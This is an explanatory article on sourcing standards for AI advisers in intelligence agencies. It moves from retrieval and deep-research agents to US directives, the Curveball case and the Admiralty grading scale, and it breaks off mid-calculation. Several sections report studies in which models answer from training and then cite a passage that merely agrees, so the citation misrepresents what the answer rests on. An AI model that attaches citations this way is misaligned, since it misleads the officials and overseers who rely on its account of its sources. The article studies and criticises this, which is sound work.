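# Sourcing and attribution standards for AI systems that advise analysts and decision makers

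## What does an AI adviser do, and what does it mean for its judgment to rest on a source?

Sourcing standards are the rules under which an intelligence service makes its analysts show what their conclusions rest on. They matter because the reader of an intelligence report can rarely check it. *AI and Expertise*, by a counterintelligence analyst with the pen name William Martin, describes intelligence as a delegation in which decision makers hand their senses and their sense-making to a service that can go where they cannot. For example, case officers recruit someone who can sit in on another government's deliberations, and satellites photograph an enemy's missiles. Analysts then turn the information collected into judgments, which are the conclusions they draw from information, analysis and assumptions.

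Some of that work now goes to AI advisers, which give analysts and decision makers findings, drafts or judgments. These systems are built on language models, software that has learned to produce text by training on a very large body of it. An official who reads in a morning brief that a neighboring army is unlikely to move before spring may be reading a sentence written by an AI adviser. As with a human analyst's sentence, the official will want to know what it rests on. It could rest on an intercept from last week, a newspaper, an assumption, or something the model learned in training two years ago. The sentence will usually have footnotes, but how well they answer that question depends on how the system reached its answer and when it added them.

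### AI advisers in intelligence agencies

On April 9, 2026, Michael Ellis, deputy director of the CIA, said at an event held by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a US policy group, that the agency had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. According to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, the agency had more than 300 AI projects in the previous year and plans to put AI "coworkers" into its analytic platforms. These will help draft key judgments, edit for clarity and compare drafts with tradecraft standards, the profession's written rules on matters such as sourcing and uncertainty. They will also sort material and flag trends for analysts to review. Ellis expects them to be in all of the agency's analytic platforms within two years, according to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026).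 He also expects officers to be managing teams of AI agents within a decade.

Ellis added that the software "won't do the thinking for our analysts." That may be hard to ensure, because drafting a key judgment, the sentence a busy reader takes away, means giving weight to some reports and leaving others out.

Accounts differ on how much people contributed to the first report. Semafor reported that no human took part, and The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, citing Politico, calls the report fully autonomous. SCSP's *AI+Intelligence Summit*, the host's own summary of the day, calls it "AI-assisted." The difference matters for sourcing because an analyst who picked and read the material can explain afterwards which item the conclusion rested on, whereas without such an analyst the only account is the system's own. The CIA plans to keep people in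 the process, at least for the AI coworkers, according to Government Executive's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*. The agency's director, John Ratcliffe, likewise said in *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon Web Services Summit* (2026) that only people can decide which path to follow, but he added that the agency would take "smart risks" and correct course as it goes, because no approach is free of risk.

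The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency circulated machine-made products before the CIA did. In 2025 its director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, described a template that the agency puts around such products, with the words "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence, which comes largely from imagery and mapping). Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’* reports that the template includes a matrix showing whether a machine analyzed the image or only disseminated the product. As Whitworth described it, the label shows a commander which steps a machine performed, which is different from identifying the image or report that the finding rests on.

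Little else is public. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published in November 2026, found that agencies use AI almost entirely in secret, and based its own account on leaked documents, procurement requests and official statements. Outsiders know how AI advisers work mostly from research on commercial and open systems, which agency systems presumably resemble.

### How an AI adviser arrives at an answer

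A language model learns by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until it predicts its training text well. It can then state many facts without consulting a document. The technical literature calls this built-in knowledge parametric because it is held in the parameters. Built-in knowledge stops at the date training ended, and the model has no stored record of which text taught it a given fact. *SearchArt* (2026) notes that a model working alone answers mainly from this knowledge, in contrast to systems that consult outside material.

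The simplest way to supply outside material is retrieval. A search program picks out passages that seem relevant to the question. The system puts those passages, the question and some instructions into the model's prompt, and the model writes its answer as a continuation of that text. This pipeline is usually called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), and *PANINI-DR* (2026) describes it as the common early approach. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) used a typical setup in a test, giving the model five numbered passages and instructing it to answer only from them, end every sentence with exactly one citation, and say it did not know if the passages were insufficient.

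This arrangement does not switch off the model's built-in knowledge. The instruction to use only the passages is just more text in the model's input, and the parameters it uses to understand a passage about an air base also hold whatever it learned about that base in training.

Newer systems, sold under names such as Deep Research, work as agents that search, read, and search again based on what they found. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) formally describes an agent that chooses at each step whether to plan, search, read, analyze or synthesize. Searching and reading bring in outside evidence, while the other three actions produce internal material such as plans and interim conclusions. All of this goes into a running state from which the agent writes the final report, so the report draws on the system's own notes as well as on documents.

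Larger systems divide the work among several agents. *Deep Research of Deep Research* (2026) describes a typical design, in which a lead agent saves a plan and creates sub-agents with particular research tasks. Each sub-agent searches independently and returns findings, and the lead agent combines them and decides whether more research is necessary. Once the research is complete, the findings go to a review agent, whose job is to make sure that every claim has a proper attribution. In such a system, the lead agent may never have seen the original document, only a sub-agent's account of it. Working memory also changes during the process, and *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of the field, treats consolidating, updating and forgetting as ordinary parts of managing it.

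In a long chain of steps, an early error can also leave no trace in the citations. *PANINI-DR* gives the example of a question about how old the president's wife was when the Camp David accords were signed. If the agent wrongly assumes the president was Ronald Reagan rather than Jimmy Carter, it can retrieve accurate information about Reagan's wife, calculate her age correctly, and return a wrong answer with a sound citation for her birth date.

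### Provenance, support and dependence

A source is an item of information, or the person or body it comes from, that serves as a basis for analysis. Three relations between a judgment and its sources are easy to confuse. *Provenance* is where an item came from and who handled it. *Support* means that what a source contains is evidence for a claim. *Dependence* means that withholding a source would change the judgment, and such a source is called decisive.

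Suppose an official asks whether the runway at a foreign air base can take heavy bombers. The model's training data included an old aviation directory that lists the runway's dimensions, and the model can answer yes from those alone. The retrieval step also supplies a recent cable in which a defense attaché writes that the runway can take heavy aircraft, and the draft answers yes and cites the cable in a footnote. The cable is real and supports the claim, so anyone who checks it will find nothing wrong. But the judgment did not depend on the cable, because the model would have given the same answer without it. The cable's provenance is a separate question. The attaché may have taken the figure from the same directory, in which case nobody has looked at the runway recently.

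If the service later withdraws the cable because someone deceived the attaché, the official will discount the judgment, even though it never depended on the cable. And if the directory was out of date, nobody will think to check it, because the footnotes don't cite it.

If a system settles on a claim and then finds a cable that supports it, the order often does not matter when the claim is a single checkable fact. It matters more when the question requires more judgment. When the reporting points both ways, a system that looks for a report agreeing with its answer will usually find one, and the official does not see the reports that disagree. The footnote then shows only that some report in the file agrees, which is much less than it seems to show. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) similarly argues that a passage which agrees with a claim it did not produce lacks confirmatory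 power.

*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) calls an attribution corroborative when it rests on a comparison of content, and contributive when it concerns what led the model to its output. The paper notes that corroborative attributions would still hold if a different model had produced exactly the same words. Support is therefore a relation between two texts, and a reader who has both can judge it. The texts alone do not show whether the output depended on the source, because dependence is a fact about one system on one occasion. For contributive attribution, the 2023 paper focused on training data, and *ContextCite* (2024) extended the idea to documents placed before the model.

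*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) combines the two in a definition. It calls a citation faithful if the model retrieved the cited document, the document supports the statement, and the document had a causal effect on the statement. If the model instead answers from built-in knowledge and then attaches a document that seems to fit, the paper calls this post-rationalization. In the paper's example, a model may answer that the capital of Germany is Berlin because a retrieved document gave it the fact, or because it already had the fact and found a document that matched. The answer and citation are identical in both cases. Some systems are designed to write the answer first and search for references afterwards, and the paper points out that their citations cannot reflect how the answer came about. A review agent that assigns sources at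 the end of a long investigation would be open to the same objection.

A model's judgment can also depend on a source that does not support it. *ContextCite* mentions the case of a model that misreads a source. A search for supporting passages would find nothing, but a method that traces causes would find the misread passage. If the attaché had written that the runway could take heavy aircraft only after repairs, and the model had dropped the condition, the cable would be decisive for the draft without supporting it, and an official would want to see that cable more than any other.

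### How often citations and dependence come apart

Wallat and colleagues found that up to 57 percent of citations were post-rationalized in a test of one large commercial model. They planted words from the model's answer in another passage and checked whether the citation moved there. Khan and Bhuyan repeated the experiment on a much smaller open model and added a control run with nothing planted, to count only the citations that the planting had caused. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article on Ledger. When the researchers appended four words of that answer to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the Ledger article was still there.

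This happened for 14.0, 9.1 and 14.8 percent of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9 percent on a set based on other web pages. Three search agents trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers did no better. However, Khan and Bhuyan gave all the models the same passages and turned off the agents' own searching, and with their samples they could have missed a difference of a few percentage points. The experiment shows that a citation can follow surface wording, but it doesn't show where the answer came from, since the model may well have taken Ledger's name from the Ledger article the first time.

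Abbas and colleagues get closer to that. They changed a fact in the retrieved passages, usually a date, to a false value and asked the question again. A model that repeats the false date has used the passages, and one that still gives the true date has answered from built-in knowledge. They call this the claim's provenance, but in the terms above it is closer to dependence. Across six open models, between 1.2 and 15.7 percent of the testable claims came from built-in knowledge. The four larger models still attached citations to 89 to 100 percent of those claims, about the same share as for claims that did come from the passages. Automated checks of whether the passages supported a claim did no better than chance at telling the two groups apart.

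The percentages depend partly on how implausible the false date was. In one of the models, the rate was 4.6 percent when the false date was two to five years from the true one and 16.3 percent when it was more than a century away. Within one family of models, the rate rose with model size from 1.2 to 13.3 percent, but the largest had 14 billion parameters, and Abbas and colleagues did not test whether the trend continues in the far larger models at the frontier. Supplying a date is also very different from weighing conflicting reports about an army's intentions. None of these three studies measured how often an AI adviser's intelligence judgments do not rest on the reports it cites for them.

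More encouragingly, in about a quarter of its cases the 14-billion-parameter model gave both the altered date and the one it had learned in training, and flagged an apparent error in the source. An official would hope for roughly the same from a careful analyst. But the model did this only where the source conflicted with what it had learned in training, and in the runway case the two agree.

US directives already require human analysts to identify the sources their judgments depend on. Extending that duty to AI advisers raises two questions. The first is whether an agency can require an AI adviser to report which sources its judgment depends on, when it most readily produces sources that support the judgment. The second is whether anyone can check such a report, for instance by withholding a source and running the adviser again with everything else the same.

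## What must a human intelligence analyst tell the reader about sources?

US intelligence analysts work under detailed sourcing rules, most of which go back to one failure. In October 2002, five months before the invasion of Iraq, the US agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint assessment for senior officials, on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. Assessments in the late 1990s had held that Iraq could have biological weapons, but the estimate concluded that it did have them, and that its program was larger and more advanced than before the 1991 Gulf War. Reports of mobile laboratories contributed a great deal to that change. Those reports came mainly from one Iraqi defector, codenamed Curveball, who had made his story up.

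### Curveball and the reform law of 2004

The CIA never had access to Curveball, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’*. Germany's intelligence service controlled him and passed his information to the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). Between January 2000 and September 2001 the DIA sent out almost 100 reports from him. All of them rested on his word alone, though their number could make the evidence look stronger. Secretary of State Colin Powell then presented Curveball's information to the UN Security Council. According to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, both major US investigations found that the CIA data Powell used relied principally on what the agency had learned indirectly from Curveball.

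One of those investigations, a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, found that the DIA's human intelligence service had not even tried to validate Curveball's reporting. It also found that analysts had discounted early signs of trouble. The signs pointed more to unstable behavior than to lying, but the commission thought analysts should have been more skeptical and passed their skepticism on.

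The other investigation, by the Senate Intelligence Committee, found that the only US intelligence official to have met Curveball had written to the CIA with doubts about him. Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman (2018), in *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, quote the deputy chief of the CIA's Iraqi Task Force, who replied that "this war's going to happen regardless of what Curve Ball said." The deputy chief added that if the doubts were honest, "we owe somebody a sentence or two of warning." The later rules required roughly this kind of warning.

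The Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004 created the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, and required the director to put a person or office in charge of analytic standards. *Assignment of responsibilities relating to analytic integrity*, the section of the U.S. Code that now contains this requirement, says that the person or office must regularly review finished intelligence in detail and may not help to produce any of it. Reviewers should check whether a product properly describes the quality and reliability of its sources, and whether it separates the underlying intelligence from the analysts' assumptions and judgments.

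ODNI turned this into two directives, both issued in 2007 and revised in 2015. Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 203 covers analytic standards in general, and ICD 206 covers sourcing. The law set four tradecraft standards, which ICD 203 expanded to eight and then nine, according to the National Intelligence University (2024).

Congress changed the oversight of these standards in December 2025. It dropped the director's required annual briefing on the product reviews, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code. It also expanded an annual report on complaints, which must now list every product that someone reported to an ombudsman or similar official over analytic standards (U.S. Congress, 2025). Agencies must now give analysts separate training on ICD 203 and can no longer fold it into other courses. Congress will probably hear more about products that somebody objected to and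 less about the routine reviews. The training and reporting duties lapse in December 2027 unless Congress renews them.

Britain held its own inquiries into the same failure, including Lord Butler's review in 2004. The later Chilcot Inquiry recommended that analysts accurately describe how robust their evidence is and scrupulously separate fact and knowledge from opinion, judgment or belief. Marcoci and colleagues note that these recommendations are similar to the American standards. But they are more general than ICD 206, which specifies when an analyst must add an endnote and what goes in it.

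### When an analyst must cite a source

ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* (ICD 206) applies to types of finished product that rest mainly on intelligence reports, diplomatic reports or public information. Its purpose is to let readers find the sources and judge their quality for themselves, without exhaustive lists. Analysts can present sourcing in four ways.

| Form | What it contains | Compulsory? |
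|---|---|---|
| Source reference citation | A numbered endnote with the originator, an identifier, the title, date, page and classification | Yes, when the text cites a source or the analysis depends on it |
| Source descriptor | A short account of what makes one source more or less credible | Yes, in the text or in the endnote |
| Appended reference citation | Background material, listed after the endnotes with a reason for each item | No |
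| Source summary statement | An assessment of all the sources together, including which matter most to the key judgments | No, but "strongly encouraged" |

An analyst must write an endnote, called a source reference citation, when the text names a source, as in "according to the embassy," or when a specific judgment, estimate, alternative hypothesis or level of confidence depends on that source. A source doesn't need an endnote just because it is relevant. If an analyst reads forty useful reports about an army and the conclusions depend on four of them, only those four need endnotes. The directive also bars analysts from using these endnotes for supplementary material unless the text cites it directly. Analysts can put such material in the appended list, but not just to show how widely they read.

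ICD 206 does not define dependence. The natural reading is that a judgment depends on a source if it would be different without it, but the wording on background material suggests a looser test. The appended list is for information that "does not expressly affect or support" a specific part of the analysis. A report that supports a judgment without being decisive therefore doesn't belong on that list, yet on a strict reading it doesn't require an endnote either. Analysts presumably cite such reports anyway, which helps readers. The ambiguity would matter more with an AI adviser, because a system that finds a supporting report after settling on its answer could always meet the looser test but would rarely meet the stricter one.

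The directive also includes no test of what a conclusion depends on, and analysts decide this for themselves. A reviewer can follow an endnote to a document and see whether it bears on the claim, but cannot easily find out whether the analyst would have reached a different conclusion without it.

The endnote should cite the most original source that presents the information in a form fit for analysis. This protects against circular reporting, in which several reports that seem independent repeat one origin. If three agencies wrote about the mobile laboratories based on one DIA report, an analyst who had read all three would cite the DIA report, and the reader would see one source instead of three. This would not have solved the whole problem with Curveball, though. Almost 100 reports came from him, and an analyst could have correctly cited a dozen of them in separate endnotes. The reader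 would also have needed to know that they all came from the same man.

A source descriptor can cover how the source knows the information, what the source wants, whether anyone has validated the reporting, and how old the information is. It is written in words, unlike the letter-and-number grades that some services use. For intelligence and diplomatic reports, analysts must take the descriptor from the report itself, and they must mark and explain any substantial change. This prevents an analyst from quietly making a weak source sound stronger. Because the descriptor comes from the report, it is only as good as the collector's knowledge of the source. In the Curveball case, nobody at the DIA had checked the source.

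A source summary statement tells the reader which sources are most important to the key judgments. It should also describe the strengths and weaknesses of the sources as a whole, and where they meaningfully corroborate or conflict with each other. ODNI considers the statement more important as a product or its sourcing becomes more complex. The directive does not require it, however, and without it a reader may have twenty endnotes and no indication of which sources the conclusion depends on.

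Some of the remaining provisions require the agency to keep sources available. If a source could change or disappear, such as a web page or a telephone call, the agency must keep a record of it for at least a year. For an estimate with a stated period of validity, the agency must keep the source information for that period or five years, whichever is shorter. It must also keep the product with its full sourcing.

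Other provisions relax the rules. An agency can ask ODNI to exempt a type of product if it expects mission-critical circumstances to consistently prevent compliance. In a crisis, it can send out a product without full sourcing, but must reissue it with the sourcing as soon as feasible and within 30 days. That is reasonable when time is short, although a decision maker may have acted on the product weeks before the sourcing arrives. Agencies remove all sourcing from products intended for public release.

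### Separating information, assumptions and judgments

ICD 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), applies more widely, to all analytic products. Under its first tradecraft standard, on the quality and credibility of sources, analysts should identify the sources and methods behind their judgments and use descriptors to explain what affects source quality. The directive also strongly encourages, but does not require, summary statements.

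The third standard requires analysts to distinguish clearly between the underlying information and their own assumptions and judgments. The directive defines an assumption as a supposition that an analyst uses to frame or support an argument. Analysts should state an assumption explicitly when it is "the linchpin of an argument" or when it bridges an important gap in the information. They should also explain how a wrong assumption would affect the judgment and, where appropriate, what signs would change their minds.

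Those duties apply to assumptions, and neither directive has an equivalent for sources. An analyst should explain what follows if a linchpin assumption is wrong, but doesn't have to explain what follows if the most important source was lying. ICD 206 comes closest by encouraging analysts to say which sources matter most. In Curveball's case, that would have told readers that the estimate relied on him, but not whether the agencies would still have believed the biological weapons existed without his reports.

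Suppose an analyst writes the following for the official from earlier, who wants to know whether a neighboring army is about to attack:

> Multiple sources indicate that the army will not attack before spring (endnotes 1 to 4). Fuel stocks at the border are low, and the army cannot move until it has rebuilt them.

The endnotes lead to a report from an officer on the army's logistics staff, another agency's assessment that repeats the officer's report, satellite images of the fuel depots, and a history of the army's winter exercises. All four are real and all are relevant. But the assessment adds nothing to the officer's report, and the history is background reading. The statement that the army cannot move is an assumption that the analyst has written as a fact. "Will not" also leaves no room for doubt. A better version might read:

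> We judge that the army is unlikely to attack before the end of March. This judgment depends mainly on an officer on the army's logistics staff, who reported on January 4 that the border depots held fuel for about three days of fighting (endnote 1). The officer sees the depots' weekly returns, but has been reporting to us for only five months and hopes for asylum. Satellite images from January 9 show no fuel trains at the two largest depots (endnote 2), though they cannot show how full the tanks are. We assume that the army would refill the depots before attacking. If it took fuel from civilian suppliers instead, it could attack within weeks, and we would expect to see it requisitioning tanker trucks. To summarize the sources, the officer's report is the most important for this judgment, and the satellite images are consistent with it but would not be enough alone. Another agency's assessment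 of January 8 repeats the officer's account and does not confirm it independently.

The second version uses "unlikely" as ICD 203 defines it, to mean a probability of 20 to 45 percent. The official can also see that most of this comes from one person with a motive to please, and can ask for a second source before sending troops home on leave. But this version is several times as long as the first, and a morning brief has limited space.

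The analyst could have added a sentence saying, for instance, that without the officer's report the chance of an attack before April would look roughly even. That might be the most useful sentence for the official. The directives allow this but do not require it, and the analyst would be guessing, because they have already read the report.

### When an agency withdraws a source report

Sometimes an agency can no longer rely on a source because it finds that a report was false or that the person behind it was lying. ODNI's *Intelligence Community Standards and Procedures for Revised or Recalled Intelligence Products* (2020), a policy memorandum that replaced one from August 2005, sets the rules for that case. It gives agencies five terms for their notices and forbids older ones such as "burn notice" and "fabrication notice." An administrative revision fixes something like a misspelling, while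 a substantive revision changes the content without invalidating it. An administrative recall withdraws a product for a technical, legal or policy reason, such as a wrong classification. A substantive recall withdraws a product because the agency seriously doubts that the information is accurate, that the source is honest or that the judgments are sound. The fifth term is for recalls that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act requires.

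The agency must send the notice to everyone who received the original, and tell them why it is withdrawing the product and what they should do. Each agency needs procedures for quickly identifying any of its own products that incorporate, repeat or are based on the withdrawn one. When an agency finds such a product, it must promptly tell its readers, especially if the recall significantly changes or invalidates the original information or analysis. Agencies must also contribute to a shared database where users can check whether a product has been withdrawn. ODNI publishes a data format for the notices, with fields for the reason and the required action, so software could do some of the work of matching notices to affected products.

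This is a partial human counterpart to removing a source from an AI adviser and running it again. The memorandum requires agencies to find the affected products and warn their readers. It says electronic links should make it easier to assess the impact of a recall, but does not describe how analysts should do so or require them to redo the analysis without the withdrawn report. The search also depends on the original citations, so if a report shaped a judgment but the analyst did not cite it, checking the endnotes will not reveal the connection.

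Analysts who do go back to the question still cannot forget what they read. Someone who has believed in mobile laboratories for two years may have interpreted a dozen other reports in that light, and removing Curveball's reports from the file does not remove those interpretations. An agency could give the remaining reports to a new analyst, but that is slow, and the new analyst may differ from the old one in other ways. A fresh run of an AI adviser would at least have no memory of the withdrawn reports, if its notes and training contained no trace of them.

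ODNI's archived list of *Intelligence Community Policy Memorandums* includes the 2020 memorandum. The list carries a notice that intelligence policies are under review for compliance with "Executive direction," so agencies may change the procedure.

### Can evaluators agree on whether a report meets the standards?

Agencies also withdraw products for reasons other than a bad source. In February 2026, the CIA (2026) announced that it was retracting or substantively revising 19 products that, in its view, did not meet tradecraft standards and were not independent of political considerations. The President's Intelligence Advisory Board had identified them after reviewing hundreds. In *CIA retracts intel reports that agency says failed to meet standards*, Lyngaas (2026) reported that the agency released three of them, on subjects including LGBT activists in the Middle East and contraception during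 the COVID-19 pandemic. In *Pulling Reports, Playing Politics*, Stabile argued that another of the released products, on women in white supremacist violence, had strong analysis and was withdrawn for political reasons.

Here two readers applied the same standards to the same text and reached opposite conclusions. Politics may explain this case, but reviewers with no political stake could also disagree if the standards are vague. Marcoci and colleagues tested this in 2018, in what they describe as the first empirical study of the ICD 203 criteria. They adapted the rating scale that ODNI's evaluators use, keeping eight of the nine tradecraft standards. The raters were postgraduate students in London who were familiar with grading rubrics but not with intelligence. They rated other people's reports on reasoning problems, mostly choosing between poor, fair, good and excellent on each standard.

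In the first experiment, 41 students had about half an hour to read the scale and then rated 27 reports, with three students to a report. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high when differences in scores come from the reports rather than from the people rating them. They treat values below 0.40 as poor and values above 0.60 as good. Agreement was 0.29 when all the standards counted equally and about zero under a scoring system that gave more weight to evidence and reasoning.

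In the second experiment, 36 new students spent 45 minutes in groups of two or three, agreeing on a rating for a practice report. They then rated 13 of the earlier reports individually. On the ten reports that had three raters, agreement rose to 0.61 with equal weights and 0.49 with the other system. Under equal weights, the correlation between the students' scores and those of experienced evaluators who knew the problems well also rose, from 0.29 to 0.61.

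Marcoci and colleagues call this "cautiously optimistic," and point out that real evaluators have far more training. At ODNI, two people review each product independently and then discuss it, and a third checks the result. With only ten reports, however, the estimate of 0.61 is imprecise, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from below zero to 0.89. The students who had practiced together also later rated the same report, so some of the improvement may come from each group settling on its own reading of the standards. The closer match with the experienced evaluators suggests that this does not explain all of the improvement.

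After the training, the students agreed more on how well a report expressed uncertainty or dealt with alternatives, but not on how well it described its sources. They still disagreed substantially about sourcing, the accuracy of judgments and the logic of the argument. The problems in the study contained all the information needed to solve them, so the task was quite different from judging whether an analyst has been candid about a defector. Professional evaluators rating real reports might agree more than the students did, or less because the material is harder.

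According to the editorial *Judgment and Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, a follow-up study, *Better Together* (Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues, 2019), found that single raters were unreliable and that a dependable assessment takes at least three. An agency that wants to know whether its analysts describe their sources properly should therefore not rely on one reviewer. *The ODNI Rating Scale* (van Gelder, 2019) questions the scale itself, including whether it is valid and whether evaluators should calculate an overall score. The large gap between the two scoring systems in the first experiment gives some reason to doubt that they should.

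Other critics argue that the failures of 2001 and 2002 were mainly failures of policy makers, which better footnotes would not have prevented. The CIA official's remark that the war would happen anyway is good evidence for this view. Still others say that the standards are common sense and analysts already followed them, or that good analysis depends on insight that no checklist can capture. Marcoci and colleagues reply that the critics expect too much of the reform, and that modest improvements are worth having. Their first experiment also counts against the claim that the standards are just common sense, because students who shared an understanding of what a standard means should have agreed more than these students did.

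The harder objection is that nobody has shown that following the standards makes analysts right more often. Marcoci and colleagues did not test this and left it to later work. They quote the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, who wrote that the agencies had made "a massive institutional bet" that good process leads to accurate judgment. In *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, Mandel and Tetlock (2018) also want agencies to run scientific tests of their methods for improving analysis. The sourcing rules would still have some value if they did not improve analysts' judgments, because a reader who knows that a judgment rests on one unvalidated defector can discount it.

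## How are sources graded, and can an AI adviser grade them?

How much a reader should trust a defector's report depends on how good the defector's earlier reports were and whether other evidence supports the new one. Many intelligence services record both judgments as a grade such as B2, in which the letter rates the source and the number rates the information. The British Admiralty's Naval Intelligence Division developed this system in the Second World War, and it is still called the Admiralty code or the NATO system.

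### The Admiralty scale

The definitions below come from a NATO standard of January 2003, which Dragos, in *STANAG 2511*, reproduces in full.

| Grade | Label | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | A tried and trusted source |
| B | Usually reliable | Successful in the past, but with some doubt in the particular case |
| C | Fairly reliable | Used occasionally, and deserves some confidence |
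| D | Not usually reliable | Unreliable more often than not |
| E | Unreliable | Used in the past, and deserves no confidence |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | Never used before |
| 1 | Confirmed by other sources | Certainly comes from a different source than the existing information |
| 2 | Probably true | Independence is uncertain, but earlier reports make it likely enough |
| 3 | Possibly true | Little confirmation, but no conflict with the target's known behavior |
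| 4 | Doubtful | Tends to conflict with earlier reports or known behavior |
| 5 | Improbable | Contradicts earlier reports, or conflicts sharply with known behavior |
| 6 | Truth cannot be judged | Nothing to compare it with |

F and 6 mean that the grader has no basis for a judgment, so they are not the worst grades. For example, a stranger who walks into an embassy with genuine war plans would start as an F.

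Under the standard, graders are to consider the letter and the number independently. An honest, well-placed source can pass on a false rumor, and a habitual liar sometimes tells the truth. If a grader marks the information down because the source has a poor record, and the reader marks it down again on seeing the letter, the poor record counts twice. Separate grades also show when a good source contradicts the rest of the file. Suppose the officer on the army's logistics staff has earned a B, and now reports an attack next week when everything else in the file points to spring. The report might be graded B5, and the official could see the conflict from that grade but not from a single grade of "medium".

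That example also shows a weakness in the number. It mostly measures how well a report fits the information the service already has, so an accurate report of a surprising event gets a low grade.

US analytic products use prose source descriptors instead, although the US Army has long used the NATO grades for raw reports. In prose, a writer can tell the official that the officer sees the depots' weekly returns and hopes for asylum, details that a grade of B2 leaves out. But a grade takes up almost no room in a morning brief, needs no translation between allies, and lets software sort ten thousand reports. The grader also has to commit to a level, whereas the writer of a descriptor can mention a worry without saying how serious it is.

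### How people use the grades

People don't keep the two grades separate very well. *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence* (Samet, 1975) describes a US Army field exercise that Baker, McKendry and Mace studied in 1968. Fewer than half of the reports carried ratings. Of those ratings, 87 percent paired a letter with the number in the same position on its scale, as in A1, B2 or C3, and 74 percent were B2.

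Some matching is natural, because good sources send true reports more often than bad ones do. But if three quarters of all ratings are the same, the reader learns very little from a B2. *Improving Information Evaluation for Intelligence Production* (Irwin and Mandel, 2019) suggests that B2 is popular because it lets graders mark a report as valuable without sounding overconfident.

Baker and Mace then compared ratings by officers on an intelligence course with the answers their school considered correct. The officers differed from the school about 15 percent of the time on reliability and 49 percent on credibility. A flow diagram that led them through simple questions did not improve their ratings.

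Samet studied what the grades meant to 37 Army captains near the end of an intelligence course, 21 of whom had used the scale before. They did the main tasks twice, two weeks apart. In one task they saw a report's letter and estimated the chance that the report carried each of the six numbers, or saw its number and did the same for the letters. Only 10 of the 37 treated the letter and number as independent. The other 27 expected a C to go with a 3, for instance, and thought other numbers less likely the further they were from 3. At the end, 24 captains said they could not truly make the two judgments independently.

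In another task, the captains estimated the probability of an event, such as an attack on their camp, given a report with a particular grade. Their average estimates were 96 percent for an A1 report, 81 percent for B2, 60 percent for C3 and 14 percent for E5. One step down in credibility (the number) lowered the estimate about as much as two steps down in reliability (the letter). An E1 report, from an unreliable source but confirmed by others, averaged about 75 percent, against about 38 percent for an A5. This weighting seems sensible, because who first made a claim hardly matters once separate sources have confirmed it. However, Mandel, Irwin and colleagues (2023) did not find this unequal weighting when they asked intelligence analysts how likely information was to be accurate.

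Individual captains' estimates varied widely around these averages. When they saw only the letter C, "fairly reliable," they put the chance that the report was true anywhere from 40 to 80 percent, and the range was the same for "possibly true." For "not usually reliable" it ran from about 15 to about 70 percent. Yet the captains mostly agreed on the order of the combined grades, with an average rank correlation of 0.89 between any two captains. Grades therefore work fairly well for deciding which of two reports to read first, but badly for telling an official how much to believe a report, because the reader may take a grade to mean 80 percent when the collector meant 40.

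These results are half a century old, and Samet excluded 12 of the 49 officers who attended both sessions because some of their answers were incoherent. Excluding them probably makes the remaining group look more consistent than officers in general.

Samet proposed a single number for how likely the report is to be true, based on everything available, including the source's record. Of the 37 captains, 21 favored replacing the two scales with one. Irwin and Mandel also want evaluators to give numerical probabilities. They would replace the all-purpose scale with flexible guidance, including a list of questions for evaluators to ask themselves, closer work between collectors and analysts, and new evaluations as more information comes in. Numbers let two people who disagree see that they disagree. But a number alone doesn't distinguish a good source who contradicts the file from a poor source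 who agrees with it, so evaluators would still have to explain their reasons in words.

Icard (2023, 2024) proposes keeping two dimensions but rating the source as honest, imprecise or dishonest, and the content as true, indeterminate or false. Unlike the letters A to F, these ratings distinguish a source who makes mistakes from one who lies, which was the main question about Curveball.

Training in information evaluation could also help, but basic courses have little time for it. *Intelligence Analysis Standards* (2026), from IALEIA, an international association of law enforcement analysts, lists information evaluation as one of 25 topics for a basic course of at least 40 hours. With equal time for each topic, a 40-hour course would spend about an hour and a half on evaluation.

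### Three reports with one origin

Even a careful grader can mislead the reader when several reports come from one original source. Suppose a truck driver who delivers fuel to the border tells friends that the army's depots there are full. A journalist hears this and mentions it to a defense attaché. The driver's cousin, an interior ministry official, tells a case officer. An allied service hears it from a businessman and passes it on. Three reports reach the same intelligence service within a week. The journalist, the ministry official and the allied service have usually been right before, so each gets a B for reliability. The reports agree, so each gets a 2 for credibility, even though all three repeat the driver's claim.

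The graders have applied the scale more or less as written. The letter describes whoever passed the information to the service, and all three of those sources are usually reliable. The driver, the only person who saw the depots, has never reported before and would get an F. The definition of a 2 adds to the problem because it covers information whose independence nobody can guarantee and counts the number of earlier reports in its favor. The first report might have been graded 3 when it arrived, then raised to a 2 because later reports repeated it.

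The captains' average for B2 can show how much this matters. Suppose the official thought beforehand that the depots were as likely to be full as not, and takes one B2 report to mean an 81 percent chance. The odds are then 81 to 19, or about 4.3 to 1. With three independent reports of that quality, the official could multiply the odds:

(81/19) × (81/19) × (81/19) ≈ 77

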